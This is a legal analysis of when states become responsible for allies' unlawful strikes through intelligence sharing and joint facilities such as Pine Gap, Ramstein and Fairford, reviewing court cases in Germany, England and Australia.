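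A record of mistaken strikes is unlikely to amount to a serious breach. A breach is serious only if it is "gross or systematic", and the commission used "systematic" to mean organised and deliberate. Engineers might use the word differently, calling the software's confusion of relatives a systematic error because it recurs in the same way. A single strike also leaves no unlawful situation for State A to help maintain, although a continuing policy of attacking civilians might create one.

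### What a poor record means under each rule

The table covers a case in which State A keeps sending locations after the newspaper report and one of those locations contributes to an unlawful strike on a family.

| Rule | Required knowledge | Who is protected | How settled it is | State A's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 | Practical certainty or wilful blindness, on the leading view | Whoever the breached rule protects | Rule settled, mental element disputed | Probably not responsible |
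| Common Article 1, duty not to assist | Between a substantial risk and near-certainty | People protected by IHL, including from armed groups | Widely accepted, but threshold unsettled | Possibly responsible |
| Common Article 1, duty to prevent | A violation the state foresaw or should have foreseen | The same people | Strongly disputed; the United States rejects the broad version | If the duty exists, in breach unless it made reasonable efforts |
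| Right to life | A real risk, on Milanovic's proposal | People within State A's jurisdiction, which may include those its data affects directly and foreseeably | Right settled, application to assistance abroad unsettled | Possibly responsible, if the family is within its jurisdiction |
| Duty to prevent genocide | A serious risk the state knew or should have known about | National, ethnic, racial and religious groups | Well settled | Not triggered by the record alone |
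| Article 41, ban on helping to maintain a serious breach | None stated; the commission assumed notice | People and states harmed by breaches of peremptory norms | Basic rule has court support, limits unclear | Probably not in breach |

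## Responsibility for joint facilities such as Pine Gap and Ramstein

In the examples so far, State A has collected a phone's location itself and sent it to State B. At a joint facility, State A may never handle the data. It may supply the land under State B's antenna, a runway for State B's bombers, or half the staff in an operations room. Each of these can be aid under Article 16, and some can make State A responsible for more than aiding State B.

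Lending territory can be enough assistance by itself to make a state responsible. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 16 cites the American bombing of Libya in April 1986, which used aircraft flown from British bases. Libya held Britain responsible for allowing this. Britain's reply that the raid was lawful self-defence addressed the legality of the raid, not how much the use of a runway contributed to it. A data relay that carries the signals controlling a weapon is more closely linked to a strike than a runway is, although it adds no information to those signals. Staff who collect or analyse intelligence supply the information itself.

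### When a host does more than assist

An Australian analyst who works beside Americans normally still acts for Australia. Article 6 of the ILC Articles makes an exception for an organ that one state places at another's disposal, such as health workers who take another government's orders during an epidemic. The borrowing state is then responsible for the organ's conduct, but only if the organ exercises that state's authority and, according to the commentary, works under its exclusive direction and control. An analyst who still answers to an Australian agency would not meet that test. For the same reason, American pilots who take off from an English airfield remain organs of the United States.

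Article 17, on directing and controlling another state's wrongful act, rarely applies to a host either. The commission meant the article to require actual direction of the operation, so influence or oversight is not enough. A host that can veto a mission does not direct it merely by letting it go ahead.

Joint conduct is more plausible. Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can hold any of them responsible, though it cannot recover more than its loss. The commission meant this to cover, among other cases, states that act through a common organ. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let Nauru proceed against Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Australia had governed the island jointly with Britain and New Zealand.

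Suppose State A and State B run a targeting cell whose officers jointly approve the strike on the house without checking who lives there. State A is then responsible for the strike itself. The family's government would not have to prove that State A knew what State B was doing, because State A's own officers broke the duty to verify the target. Few known joint facilities seem to approve strikes jointly. If the two states jointly intercept the phone but only State B decides what to attack, their joint act is the interception, and State A's responsibility for aiding the strike still depends on Article 16.

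A host can also commit a wrong of its own by lending territory for an unlawful war. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression, acts of aggression include allowing another state to use territory placed at its disposal to attack a third state unlawfully. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) argues that permission to use a base would not necessarily amount to aggression and that deeper involvement may be needed. The definition does not mention deeper involvement, but it lets the Security Council consider the gravity of the conduct.

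### Whether sharing intelligence makes a state a party to the conflict

A state that becomes a party to an armed conflict exposes its forces and military sites to attacks that IHL permits. Party status is a separate issue from responsibility, because a party may fight entirely lawfully and a state may be responsible for assisting a war crime without being a party.

No treaty specifies how much help makes a state a party to an armed conflict. Lawyers have debated this especially since 2022, when Western governments began giving Ukraine intelligence on Russian forces. A common view is that it depends on how directly the help contributes to the fighting. A yearly assessment of an enemy's army would not make State A a party, but live coordinates for a particular strike might, because finding the target is part of the attack. The rules for individuals support this view. The International Committee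 of the Red Cross considers that a civilian who passes on targeting intelligence for a specific attack takes a direct part in hostilities.

The argument against treating a state that supplies targeting data as a party to the conflict is that the receiving state still chooses the target and fires the weapon. A low threshold could also spread wars, since an enemy could treat every supplier of intelligence as an opponent. When a foreign state supports a government against an armed group, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers whether the state's action relates to the conduct of hostilities, supports a party and is based on an official decision. An automatic feed of live locations could meet all three conditions, even if no official chose to take part in any particular strike. It is less clear whether the same approach applies to wars between states.

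In 2026, Iran declared "all bases, facilities, and assets of the hostile forces in the region" to be legitimate targets. Chatham House says attacking them all would be lawful only if every facility in a third state were involved in the conflict. The Gulf states that host American bases insisted they had allowed no attacks from those bases, but Iran struck several of these states.

### What Pine Gap does

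Pine Gap is an intelligence base near Alice Springs that Australia and the United States run together. Much of the public knowledge about it comes from technical studies by Richard Tanter, Desmond Ball and Bill Robinson. According to *Does Pine Gap place Australia at risk of complicity in genocide* (Tanter, 2024), the base controls four American signals-intelligence satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth. The satellites can pick up signals from satellite phones, radars, missile telemetry and the microwave links that carry many mobile calls. A separate system at the base intercepts signals that foreign communications satellites send to the ground. Pine Gap also handles data on missile launches.

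Pine Gap is joint in some respects. Australians and Americans each make up about half the staff, and Australians work in every section except the American cryptographic room. They help decide what the satellites should collect, and Australia may obtain all the data that passes through the base. But Tanter calls its higher management "an entirely American affair". The chief has always come from the CIA, and the NSA routinely receives the intelligence.

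Australia does more than host Pine Gap, which matters for its responsibility. When Australian staff there help to locate a phone, their work is Australia's own conduct, whoever manages the base.

Australian governments describe their role as "full knowledge and concurrence". Stephen Smith, then defence minister, told parliament in 2013 that full knowledge means Australia understands in detail every capability and activity on its territory. Under his definition, concurrence means Australia approves a capability's presence in the country, not every task the capability performs.

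The first half of the formula could help a claimant, since a government that professes detailed knowledge of a base cannot easily claim not to know what the base does. The second half helps Australia, because a minister can know that a satellite finds phones and approve that function without knowing that one of those phones will lead to an unlawful strike. Responsibility under Article 16 depends on knowing that the assistance will lead to such a strike.

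### Claims about Gaza and the 2024 complaint

Australian officials rarely discuss operations at the joint facilities. In February 2024 a senator asked Rachel Noble, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, about suggested links between Pine Gap and the war in Gaza. Noble replied that governments had long declined to comment on operations at the base. Governments have made exceptions, as in 1991, when the defence minister Robert Ray described how Nurrungar, a companion base, had supported coalition forces in that year's Gulf War.

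Most claims about Pine Gap's role in Gaza come from outside government. Tanter calculates that three of the four satellites could cover the territory, which shows what the base could collect but not what it did collect. David Rosenberg, a former employee, said in 2023 that the base was gathering intelligence useful to Israel, but he had left 15 years earlier. In November 2023 American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that their own intercepts had helped them conclude that Hamas was using Gaza's largest hospital, but according to Tanter's account of the story, they did not say where the intercepts came from.

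On 27 March 2024 Tanter complained to the inspector-general of intelligence and security, an independent official who reviews whether Australian agencies act lawfully and properly. Tanter asked the inspector-general to examine whether the Australian Signals Directorate's work at Pine Gap made Australia complicit in genocide, citing the satellites' coverage, the flow of data to the NSA and the NSA's agreements with Israel. The complaint relied on the International Court of Justice's order of 26 January 2024, which found at least some of the rights South Africa claimed under the Genocide Convention plausible. It also quoted UN experts who said that states must not share military intelligence where there is "a clear risk" that it would be used unlawfully.

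Tanter also reasoned that, because neither Australia nor the United States had announced limits on sharing, they had probably set none in secret. This is the weakest step in his argument, because governments do keep such limits secret. The public learned only years later that American law had restricted what the NSA could tell Israel in 2006.

Tanter (2025), in *Pine Gap, Gaza and Australian complicity in genocide*, gives a timeline of correspondence about the complaint but lists no finding by the inspector-general. Even a favourable finding would have limited effect, because the inspector-general can review the Australian agency but not the NSA or Israel, and cannot rule on Australia's responsibility to other states.

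### Ministers' answers during the Iran war

Two days after the war began, an interviewer asked the defence minister, Richard Marles, whether Australia had provided practical support for the strikes, "including the use of US facilities on Australian soil, joint facilities". Marles said "No", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Radio Interview, ABC Radio National* (2026). He added that the United States had neither asked for help nor told Australia about the attack beforehand.

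That denial is hard to reconcile with a base that constantly sends intelligence to the NSA, unless Marles meant that Australia had done nothing special for these strikes. It also covers only the first days. The New Daily's *The spy base we’re not supposed to know about is getting bigger* (2026) reports that by October defence experts were saying the United States was probably using intelligence from Pine Gap in its strikes on Iran, and that the government was refusing to say how anyone used it. The article does not name the experts. It also reports that an Alice Springs court had received evidence alleging that the base assisted Israeli operations in Gaza, though this does not mean the court accepted the allegation.

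When asked whether the war was legal, Marles said this was ultimately a matter for the United States and Israel. The foreign ministry (DFAT) also leaves it to those governments to explain their legal basis, in internal talking points in *Middle East Regional Conflict 2026* (2026). That may be sensible diplomacy, but under Article 16 Australia cannot leave the legal assessment of a strike to the state that carries it out.

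Australia's link to the war became clearer when it sent an E-7A Wedgetail, a military radar aircraft, to help defend the Gulf states from Iranian missiles and drones. In *Defence Minister concedes Australian surveillance plane is feeding intelligence to US*, Greene reports that Marles confirmed the aircraft's data went through the Combined Air Operations Centre in Qatar. That centre commands air operations for US Central Command, which was also bombing Iran. When reporters asked whether Australia could "ringfence" the data from offensive use, Marles repeated that the aircraft was there in a defensive capacity but did not describe any barrier.

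Attribution is simple here because the aircraft and its crew are Australian. How much the data contributed to any strike is uncertain. Suppose the Wedgetail tracks a missile heading for the United Arab Emirates. The track helps a battery there shoot the missile down, and it may also help American planners locate the launcher. If they bomb the launcher, the same data has served both the defence of the Emirates and the war on Iran. The aircraft's defensive mission would not defeat a claim about the second use if Australia was practically certain of that use and the strike was unlawful. According to Greene's headline, the aircraft also feeds intelligence to Israel, but Marles's quoted answers confirm only American involvement in the centre.

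### How the Ramstein relay works

Ramstein, an American air base in south-west Germany, relays data between drone pilots and their aircraft. American drones over Yemen usually took off from Djibouti, while their pilots were in the United States (Talmon, 2021, *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*). The pilots' commands crossed the Atlantic by fibre-optic cable to Ramstein, where a satellite station relayed them to the drones.

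In April 2010 and November 2011, the US Air Force told the German defence ministry about its plans, including the use of the Ramstein station to control armed drones abroad, and Germany raised no objection. Frau and Brunner (2026) recount this in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, their analysis of the case that followed.

In August 2012 an American drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber. Three Yemenis sued Germany in October 2014 to make it stop the United States from using Ramstein for such strikes. They relied on the right to life in Germany's constitution, not on Article 16. According to Pirnay's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln*, they argued that this right belongs to everyone, including foreigners abroad, and that Ramstein supplied any link to Germany that the law might require. A separate lawsuit against the United States failed in February 2016, when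 an American court considered the strike's legality a political question and declined to examine it.

### The case in the lower courts

The administrative court in Cologne dismissed the claim in May 2015, holding that the government had wide discretion over how to protect life abroad.

The higher administrative court in Münster partly reversed this in March 2019. It accepted that Yemen's government had consented to American force and that there was an armed conflict with al-Qaida's branch there, so drone strikes were not unlawful in themselves. But it found "weighty indications" that at least some strikes broke international law. American officials seemed to treat too many people "associated" with al-Qaida as targets, and the German government had no reliable information about independent investigations of doubtful strikes. The court told the government to satisfy itself that the American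 practice was lawful and, if necessary, to press for compliance, but did not order it to close the relay.

The Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig overturned that judgment in November 2020, mainly for these reasons, which appear in the translated extracts in Rešlová, in *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*:

- A "purely technical transmission process" did not connect Germany closely enough to the strikes. Something with a "relevant decision-making character" had to happen on German soil, such as evaluating information.
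- Germany had to act only if past violations gave concrete reason to expect more. Münster had relied too much on general American statements and had not established enough facts about particular strikes.
- The government had done enough by consulting Washington and obtaining an assurance that the United States neither launched nor controlled drones from Ramstein and obeyed German law there.

The assurance seems compatible with everything the Yemenis claimed, because a base can relay a pilot's commands without launching or controlling the drone.

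### The Constitutional Court's two conditions

Two of the claimants took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 15 July 2025. The court held that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of IHL, even when the victims are foreigners abroad. This mandate becomes a concrete duty that an individual can enforce only if two conditions are met. The first is a "sufficient connection" between the case and German public authority, as translated in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025). The second is "a serious danger of systematic violation" of the international rules that protect life.

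The connection depends on all the circumstances and requires a specific German contribution of some weight. Frau and Brunner write that the relay met this condition because it was central to the drone missions and infrastructure for them had been built on German soil. This approach is much broader than the Leipzig court's, since a relay no longer has to make or influence a decision. Some reports of the judgment say only that the case did not meet the requirements, without separating the two conditions.

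The claim failed on the second condition, which requires weighty evidence that an ally breaks the rules systematically, not just a possible or isolated violation. Such evidence can come from international courts or human rights organisations. In assessing it, German courts must give great weight to their government's view of the law, provided that view is tenable. The court considered the American interpretation of who may be attacked, and of how much civilian harm is excessive, to be tenable. It found that American practice, as the lower courts had established it, stayed within that interpretation.

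A state can therefore win such a case without showing that every strike was lawful. That limits the judgment's relevance to Article 16, which the court did not apply. Article 16 can cover a single strike if the host knew enough about it, and an international court would not have to accept Germany's reading of IHL just because it was tenable. But the German duty is wider in that it can require action before anyone dies and does not depend on near-certain knowledge.

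The claimants called the judgment "dangerous and disturbing", and it left them with no obvious next step. Their supporters at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a Berlin legal organisation, found it useful because German courts can still review violations of international law in future cases, as the lawyer Andreas Schüller notes in the organisation's *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025).

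The next attempt also failed when, in February 2026, the Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint by a Palestinian man from Gaza against German exports of tank parts to Israel. Frau and Brunner think that the decision consolidated the Ramstein approach. In *Discretion Without Limits* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), ECCHR's lawyers object that the court never tested the facts against its two conditions, because it held that the man could not challenge the export licences at all. They supported both claims, so their criticism is partisan, but it identifies a real problem, because the two conditions are of little use to victims who cannot get a court to apply them.

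### Fairford and Diego Garcia in the Iran war

Britain had more control over its part in the Iran war than Germany had over the relay at Ramstein, because the United States asked before using British bases for its aircraft. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, initially refused, but on 1 March 2026 he agreed to let them use RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean for "defensive" action against missiles and drones in Iran.

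The government published a summary of the attorney general's legal advice, which Chatham House quotes. The advice relied on collective self-defence, the right to help a state that is under attack and asks for help. American aircraft could use the bases to strike only "missile facilities in Iran which were involved in launching strikes at regional allies", and those allies had to be "countries not previously involved in the conflict". The permission therefore did not cover strikes to protect Israel or American forces. Extending it to other targets, such as sites that threatened shipping, would need a separate legal justification.

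The British position depends on treating the defence of the Gulf states as separate from the wider American campaign. If it was separate, the strikes from Fairford could be lawful even in an unlawful war, and Britain would not be assisting a wrongful act.

The limit may be impossible to apply. Chatham House points out that one Iranian site may have fired at Israel, at American forces and at a Gulf state, and that planners can hardly know which state it will fire at next. American crews might also resent protecting the Gulf states but not their own colleagues. Iran could not tell from the ground which raids were defensive. These difficulties make it more likely that some raids went beyond the permission, though they do not make a permitted strike unlawful.

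It is also unclear whether the Americans were exercising their own right of self-defence or acting under a kind of British licence, a question Chatham House raises. The answer probably makes little difference to attribution, because American crews under American command remain organs of the United States and Britain is the host that gave permission. If Britain knew that a raid would exceed the limit and let it take off anyway, Article 16 could apply to that permission.

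Britain has a harder time avoiding the question of whether it is a party to the conflict. British aircraft had been helping to intercept Iranian missiles and drones since the start of the war. Chatham House thinks this already made Britain a party to the conflict between Iran and the Gulf states, even if its role was defensive. If so, Britain became a party through its own pilots' actions rather than by letting another state use its runways.

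### What each host could know about AI

None of these official statements mentions AI, so a host could know about it only through its own role at the facility.

| Host's contribution | What the host can observe | What it would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: staff and land at Pine Gap | What the satellites collect, and some of the requests behind it | Which intercepts entered a targeting system, and what happened next |
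| Australia: the Wedgetail | What the aircraft detected and sent | Whether planners used the data for strikes on Iran |
| Germany: land for the Ramstein relay | That the relay exists and what it is for | How the United States chose its targets, and whether anyone at the base analysed data for strikes |
| Britain: Fairford and Diego Garcia | When American aircraft leave and return | What each raid will hit, and why the target falls within the permission |

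Australia probably has its best chance of noticing the use of AI at the collection stage. If Pine Gap stopped receiving requests for data on the phones of a few named commanders and began receiving requests for data on every phone in a province, Australian staff might suspect that software was searching the results for patterns. They would still not see the score the software gave a particular house, or whether an officer checked it. Australia can no longer track data from the Wedgetail aircraft once the operations centre combines it with other feeds.

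Germany would learn almost nothing from the relay at Ramstein, because the pilot's commands pass through it after someone has chosen the target, with or without AI. The position could be different if the analysis took place at the base, where ECCHR says the United States has its largest data distribution and analysis centre outside its own territory. The Leipzig court said that "technical processes" as well as human actions can have a decision-making character. A model on a server at Ramstein that marked people in drone footage as likely fighters might therefore meet even the court's strict test, although no officer in Germany chose a target.

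Britain's own condition gives it the best reason to ask about AI, because someone has to decide whether each missile site fired at an uninvolved state, and American planners might use software to match past launches to sites. Suppose the software matches 90 sites out of 100 correctly. The other ten may be real missile sites, and so lawful targets under IHL, yet fall outside the British permission. Britain could catch such mistakes without understanding the model by asking for the launch records behind each target before the aircraft took off. If officials suspected that the records would show raids outside the limit, and chose for that reason not to ask, Britain would be close to wilful blindness about its own condition.

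## UK court cases on intelligence sharing, and the limits of international courts

If British officials knowingly let a raid go beyond the permission, the victims' families would still need a court willing to decide whether this broke the law. German judges examined the facts behind the Ramstein claim, which English judges have mostly declined to do in similar cases. In their leading case on sharing a target's location, English judges did not decide whether the sharing was lawful.

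### Noor Khan's claim

On 17 March 2011 a drone fired a missile at an outdoor meeting of local elders in Datta Khel, in Pakistan's North Waziristan, held to settle a commercial dispute. The strike killed Malik Daud Khan, who was presiding, and 49 others, according to his son, Noor Khan, in the English High Court case *Khan v SSFCA* (2012). Noor Khan said the CIA had operated the drone. He went to court in Pakistan and England to try to stop further strikes. The Peshawar High Court declared the CIA's strikes illegal in 2013, but it had no power over the United States.

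Khan's evidence against Britain came from the press. In July 2010 the *Sunday Times* quoted an official as saying that GCHQ used telephone intercepts to give the Americans "locational intelligence" on leading militants in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Foreign Secretary would neither confirm nor deny this. The article appeared eight months before the strike, so it was evidence of a general practice but could not show that GCHQ had helped locate the meeting in Datta Khel.

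Khan did not rely on Article 16 or ask for compensation. He sought judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully, and built his case on English criminal law:

1. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it is an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while intending to assist it, or while believing both that someone will commit the crime and that one's own act will help.
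2. English courts can try a British citizen for a murder committed abroad. Khan argued that, under Schedule 4 to the Act, a GCHQ officer could therefore be guilty of assisting a killing in Pakistan, even if the CIA officer who carried it out was not British and could not be tried in England.
3. Combatant immunity, which protects soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts of war, would not apply. CIA officers are not members of the armed forces, and Khan argued that there was no armed conflict in Pakistan in the legal sense.
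4. The Foreign Secretary had no power to authorise a crime, and so had to publish a policy on when officers could lawfully pass on a person's location.

Khan argued in the alternative that officers risked assisting war crimes or crimes against humanity.

The two beliefs in the first step closely resemble what, on the leading view, a state must know under Article 16. They are also harder to prove than the state of mind in Khan's original claim, which referred to an officer "foreseeing a serious risk" that the CIA would use the location to kill someone.

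### The High Court's refusal

A claimant needs the court's permission to proceed to a full judicial review. The High Court refused permission in December 2012, and only some of its reasons concerned the United States.

Lord Justice Moses thought that a declaration about the criminal law would be useless without precise facts, because an officer's guilt would depend on what the officer did, what effect it had, and what the officer knew or believed. He also considered it "little more than fanciful" to suppose that GCHQ staff had more than an inkling of how others used their work, if the agency was anything like Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. This reasoning has less force under Article 16, because a state can know things through a liaison officer or a minister that the analyst who located the phone does not.

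Khan argued that no one was likely to prosecute GCHQ staff, so a declaration was the only way to test whether the sharing was legal. Moses replied that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and independent commissioners already oversaw the agency. Victims could also complain about GCHQ to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but if it rejected a complaint, it would not say whether GCHQ had acted lawfully or had not been involved.

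In 2015 an RAF drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, in Syria. The committee's chair, Dominic Grieve, later said it could not be sure that it had received "the full facts" about how ministers authorised the strike, according to Rights Watch (UK)'s *Upper tribunal rejects the uk government's blanket national security claim*. If the committee could not be sure it had the full facts about a British strike, its oversight of British help with American strikes is a doubtful substitute for a court.

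Moses also held that the claim would require a court to judge American conduct, because the court could not decide whether a GCHQ officer had assisted a crime without asking what crime the CIA officer had committed. A Foreign Office official gave evidence that even a substantive government response to the claim would probably harm national security and relations with Britain's most important ally.

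### The Court of Appeal's reasoning

In January 2014 the Court of Appeal also ruled against Khan, although it was sympathetic to his reading of English law. It called his arguments on Schedule 4 "persuasive", according to *Drones challenge barred by act of state doctrine* (2014), a summary by Brick Court Chambers, where his barristers practised. Just Security's *UK Court Rules against Alleged Pakistani Drone Victim (Noor Khan)* quotes the court as saying it was "certainly not clear" that combatant immunity would protect a British national tried in England for murder over a drone strike.

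The claim failed because of the foreign act of state rule, under which English courts generally do not judge the sovereign acts of other governments. Khan argued that the court did not need to judge the CIA. It had only to imagine a British drone operator and ask whether that person would be guilty of murder under English law. The judges answered that the real operators had done the same thing, so a finding of murder against the imaginary one would condemn the United States. Khan wanted a ruling only on British officials, but this did not help him because, as Brick Court Chambers reports, Lord Dyson, who gave the judgment, thought American officials would take the findings as criticism of their own conduct.

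The rule has exceptions for breaches of clearly established international law, acts contrary to English public policy and grave violations of human rights. The court held that none applied. Nuhanovic Foundation's *The Queen on the Application of Noor Kahn* finds this remarkable in a case about more than 40 deaths. Just Security's *Noor Khan* also calls the conclusion puzzling, but notes that Khan does not seem to have argued for an exception. That would have meant openly challenging the American strikes, which his lawyers were trying to avoid.

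Khan's solicitors objected that English courts should be able to judge their own government's conduct whether or not it acts with another state, according to Leigh Day's *UK Courts do not have jurisdiction on drone strike legal case*. The objection has force, because Parliament had apparently made it possible for a helper to be guilty even when the killer was beyond the reach of English law, and a ruling on GCHQ's duties would not have bound the United States. But Khan's claim could not be entirely separated from American conduct, because whether the killing was murder depended partly on whether the United States was fighting an armed conflict in Pakistan.

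A narrower claim might have avoided the problem. For example, Khan could have asked whether the Foreign Secretary had considered the legal risk to GCHQ staff before authorising them to share locations. A court could have decided that without making a finding about any strike, although government secrecy would still have made the question hard to answer.

### Why English courts rarely apply international law to foreign policy

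Lawyers call a question non-justiciable if it is unsuitable for a court to decide. This may be, for example, because of foreign act of state or because the claim depends on a treaty that Parliament has not made part of English law.

Ministers can sign treaties, but only Parliament can change the law, so English courts interpret an unincorporated treaty only when they must do so to answer a question of domestic law. Judges call this link to domestic law a "domestic foothold". In 2002 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament asked for a ruling on whether a UN resolution allowed Britain to attack Iraq, relying on the prime minister's statement that Britain would always act in accordance with international law. The court held that the statement did not provide a foothold, and that policing Britain's conduct towards other states was a task for the International Court of Justice.

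Article 16 is a rule of customary international law, not a treaty provision, but this gives claimants limited help in English courts. Judges can draw on customary international law when they develop the common law, but it does not automatically become part of English law.

### What Belhaj v Straw changed

Three years after *Noor Khan*, the UK Supreme Court made it easier to sue the government for helping an ally in *Belhaj and another v Straw and others* (2017). The claimants were the Libyan dissident Abdel Hakim Belhaj, his wife Fatima Boudchar, and Yunus Rahmatullah, a Pakistani whom British forces had detained in Iraq and handed to the Americans. Belhaj and Boudchar alleged that MI6 had faxed their whereabouts to Libyan intelligence in March 2004, which led to a plan to take them to Libya by force. They also relied on a letter, allegedly from a senior MI6 officer, that congratulated Libya's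 intelligence chief on Belhaj's arrival and called it "the least we could do for you and for Libya".

The government argued that English courts could not hear the claims because the people who had detained and allegedly tortured the claimants worked for other states. The court unanimously disagreed. Lord Mance refused to extend the foreign act of state doctrine to every sovereign act abroad. He accepted that courts should not judge some of these acts, but said they must decide case by case, considering whether the claim involves fundamental rights such as liberty, access to justice and freedom from torture. He also rejected a separate rule that would stop a case whenever the Foreign Office said it would embarrass Britain, though courts could still consider harm to foreign relations.

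Mance noted that British officials could claim immunity in any foreign court. If English courts also refused to hear the claims, no court could try those officials for their alleged part in the abuse.

The Supreme Court allowed the claims to proceed to trial without deciding whether the allegations were true, and Belhaj and Boudchar settled theirs after the government apologised in 2018. In a later case, Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, alleged that British agencies had sent the CIA questions for his interrogation while knowing that it was torturing him. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that English law governed his claim, not the laws of the countries where the CIA had held him. This ruling makes it simpler to sue over information that British officials sent from London.

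### Would Noor Khan lose now?

Khan would have a better argument today. The Court of Appeal objected that a ruling for him would imply criticism of the United States, but in 2017 the Supreme Court allowed claims that also implied such criticism. The right to life is as fundamental as freedom from torture. If the strikes took place outside any armed conflict, as Khan claimed, a government killed people without trial.

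But torture is never lawful, so a court can condemn it without assessing the war around it. A drone strike may be lawful, depending on whether there was an armed conflict, whom the operators were aiming at and how much harm they expected. Lord Sumption wrote in Belhaj that the clearest cases for judicial restraint were "acts of force in international space or on the territory of another state", a description that fits a missile strike in Pakistan.

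Belhaj also did not remove the High Court's objection to making general declarations about crime on uncertain facts, so Khan would probably lose again if he brought the same claim now. He would have a better chance if he sought damages for his father's death and had evidence that GCHQ supplied the location used in that strike, because he would then be asserting a private right over a past event, as in Belhaj. No English court has yet allowed such a claim about a strike to go to trial.

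### Al-Haq and the F-35 parts

The closest recent English case concerned aircraft parts instead of intelligence. In September 2024 the government suspended licences for exports that Israel might use in Gaza, because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with IHL. It exempted F-35 fighter parts that went into an international supply chain from which Israel could draw. Ministers said they could not cut off Israel alone without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, which they considered vital to NATO.

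Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, relying on the Genocide Convention, the Arms Trade Treaty, Common Article 1, and Articles 16 and 41 of the ILC Articles. The High Court rejected the claim on 30 June 2025 in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (2025), for reasons that would apply at least as strongly to intelligence sharing.

Al-Haq argued that the government's export criteria provided a domestic foothold because they commit the government to respecting Britain's international obligations. The court disagreed, because ministers had deliberately made the F-35 exception outside the criteria and because the decision concerned defence and foreign relations, which are matters for a government accountable to Parliament. The court also found no foothold in the statement that the exception was consistent with international law.

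Even if there had been a foothold, the court would have asked only whether the government's view of the law was tenable (reasonably arguable). This test came from a 2008 case about a corruption inquiry that prosecutors had dropped after Saudi Arabia threatened to withdraw counterterrorism cooperation. The court held that the extent of Britain's duty to ensure respect under Common Article 1 was not justiciable and that the government's position was tenable in any case, so it did not decide how far the duty extends. Because Common Article 1 is so disputed, a minister could share data on a narrow reading of the duty and be fairly confident that an English court would not overrule that reading.

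The tenability test does not apply in every case. Lord Sumption held in 2017 that a court must decide a point of international law if it needs to do so to resolve a justiciable dispute and the answer is ascertainable. Al-Haq tried to bring its case within this rule by arguing that the duty not to facilitate another state's wrongful acts was, or should become, part of the common law. The court refused permission on that ground as well.

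Al-Haq accepted that relying on Articles 16 and 41 would require the court to decide whether Israel's conduct was lawful. The High Court cited Noor Khan and held that a ruling against Britain would necessarily condemn Israel. It left open whether the public policy exception discussed in Belhaj could allow such a claim. Noor Khan is therefore still good law, but no court has settled how far the exception limits it.

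On 12 November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), relying mainly on the finding that ministers had not claimed to apply the export criteria when they made the exception. Such a refusal normally ends a case in the English courts. Lawyers who opposed the exports said in GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* (2025) that both Parliament and the courts had failed to hold the government to account.

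The 2019 ruling on arms sales to Saudi Arabia had a different outcome because the government said it was applying its export criteria, so judges could check whether it had done so rationally. A published policy on sharing targeting data might let claimants bring a similar challenge, which makes Khan's request for one more important than it first appears. But the Al-Haq judgment suggests that ministers could block such a challenge by announcing an exception to the policy.

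### Australia's Habib case

Australian judges have been more willing to hear claims that their government helped an ally break the law. Pakistani authorities arrested Mamdouh Habib, an Australian citizen, in October 2001, and he was later held in Egypt, Afghanistan and Guantánamo Bay. He sued the Australian government for damages, alleging that Pakistani, Egyptian and US officials had tortured him with the help of Australian officials.

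The government relied on the foreign act of state doctrine, but in 2010 the Full Federal Court unanimously let the claim proceed. Justice Jagot emphasised that Parliament had made torture and serious war crimes punishable in Australia even when foreign officials commit them abroad, so courts could hardly refuse to examine such conduct. Justice Perram relied on Australia's constitution, under which courts must be able to decide whether the government and its officers have exceeded their powers.

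Perram's reasoning would be especially useful to someone suing over Pine Gap, because it does not depend on torture. A claimant could argue that an Australian officer had no lawful power to help with a war crime, whoever fired the missile. Jagot's reasoning could also help if the strike would be a crime under Australian law, but not if it was only a careless breach of the duty to verify.

*Habib* is a limited precedent. The government settled before trial, so no court decided whether Australian officials had helped with torture. Habib could also describe his own treatment and, on his account, had met Australian officials while in custody, whereas a family whose house was destroyed by a missile would probably have no first-hand evidence of Australian involvement.

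### Consent and absent states at the International Court of Justice

English judges have suggested that disputes about Britain's conduct towards other states belong in the International Court of Justice. But only states can bring a case there, and both sides must have consented to the court's jurisdiction, whether in a treaty, for a particular dispute, or by a general declaration.

Britain has made a general declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but it excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members. Pakistan is a member, so it could not use the declaration to sue Britain over the Datta Khel strike. Iran made a declaration in 2023, but only for disputes about state immunities. Germany's declaration excludes disputes about the military use of its territory, which would rule out most claims about the Ramstein relay. The United States withdrew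 its general acceptance in the mid-1980s, after the court took up Nicaragua's case about the contras.

The Genocide Convention gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes between its parties, unless they have opted out, as the United States has. The Geneva Conventions have no clause giving the court jurisdiction. A state that wants to sue another for helping an ally carry out careless strikes may therefore have to frame its case as one about genocide, which is much harder to prove.

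The second obstacle is the Monetary Gold rule, named after a 1954 case about gold that German forces had taken from Rome during the Second World War. Italy claimed Albania's gold as compensation for a wrong it said Albania had committed. The court refused to decide the claim because Albania was not a party and its legal interests would have been "the very subject-matter" of the decision.

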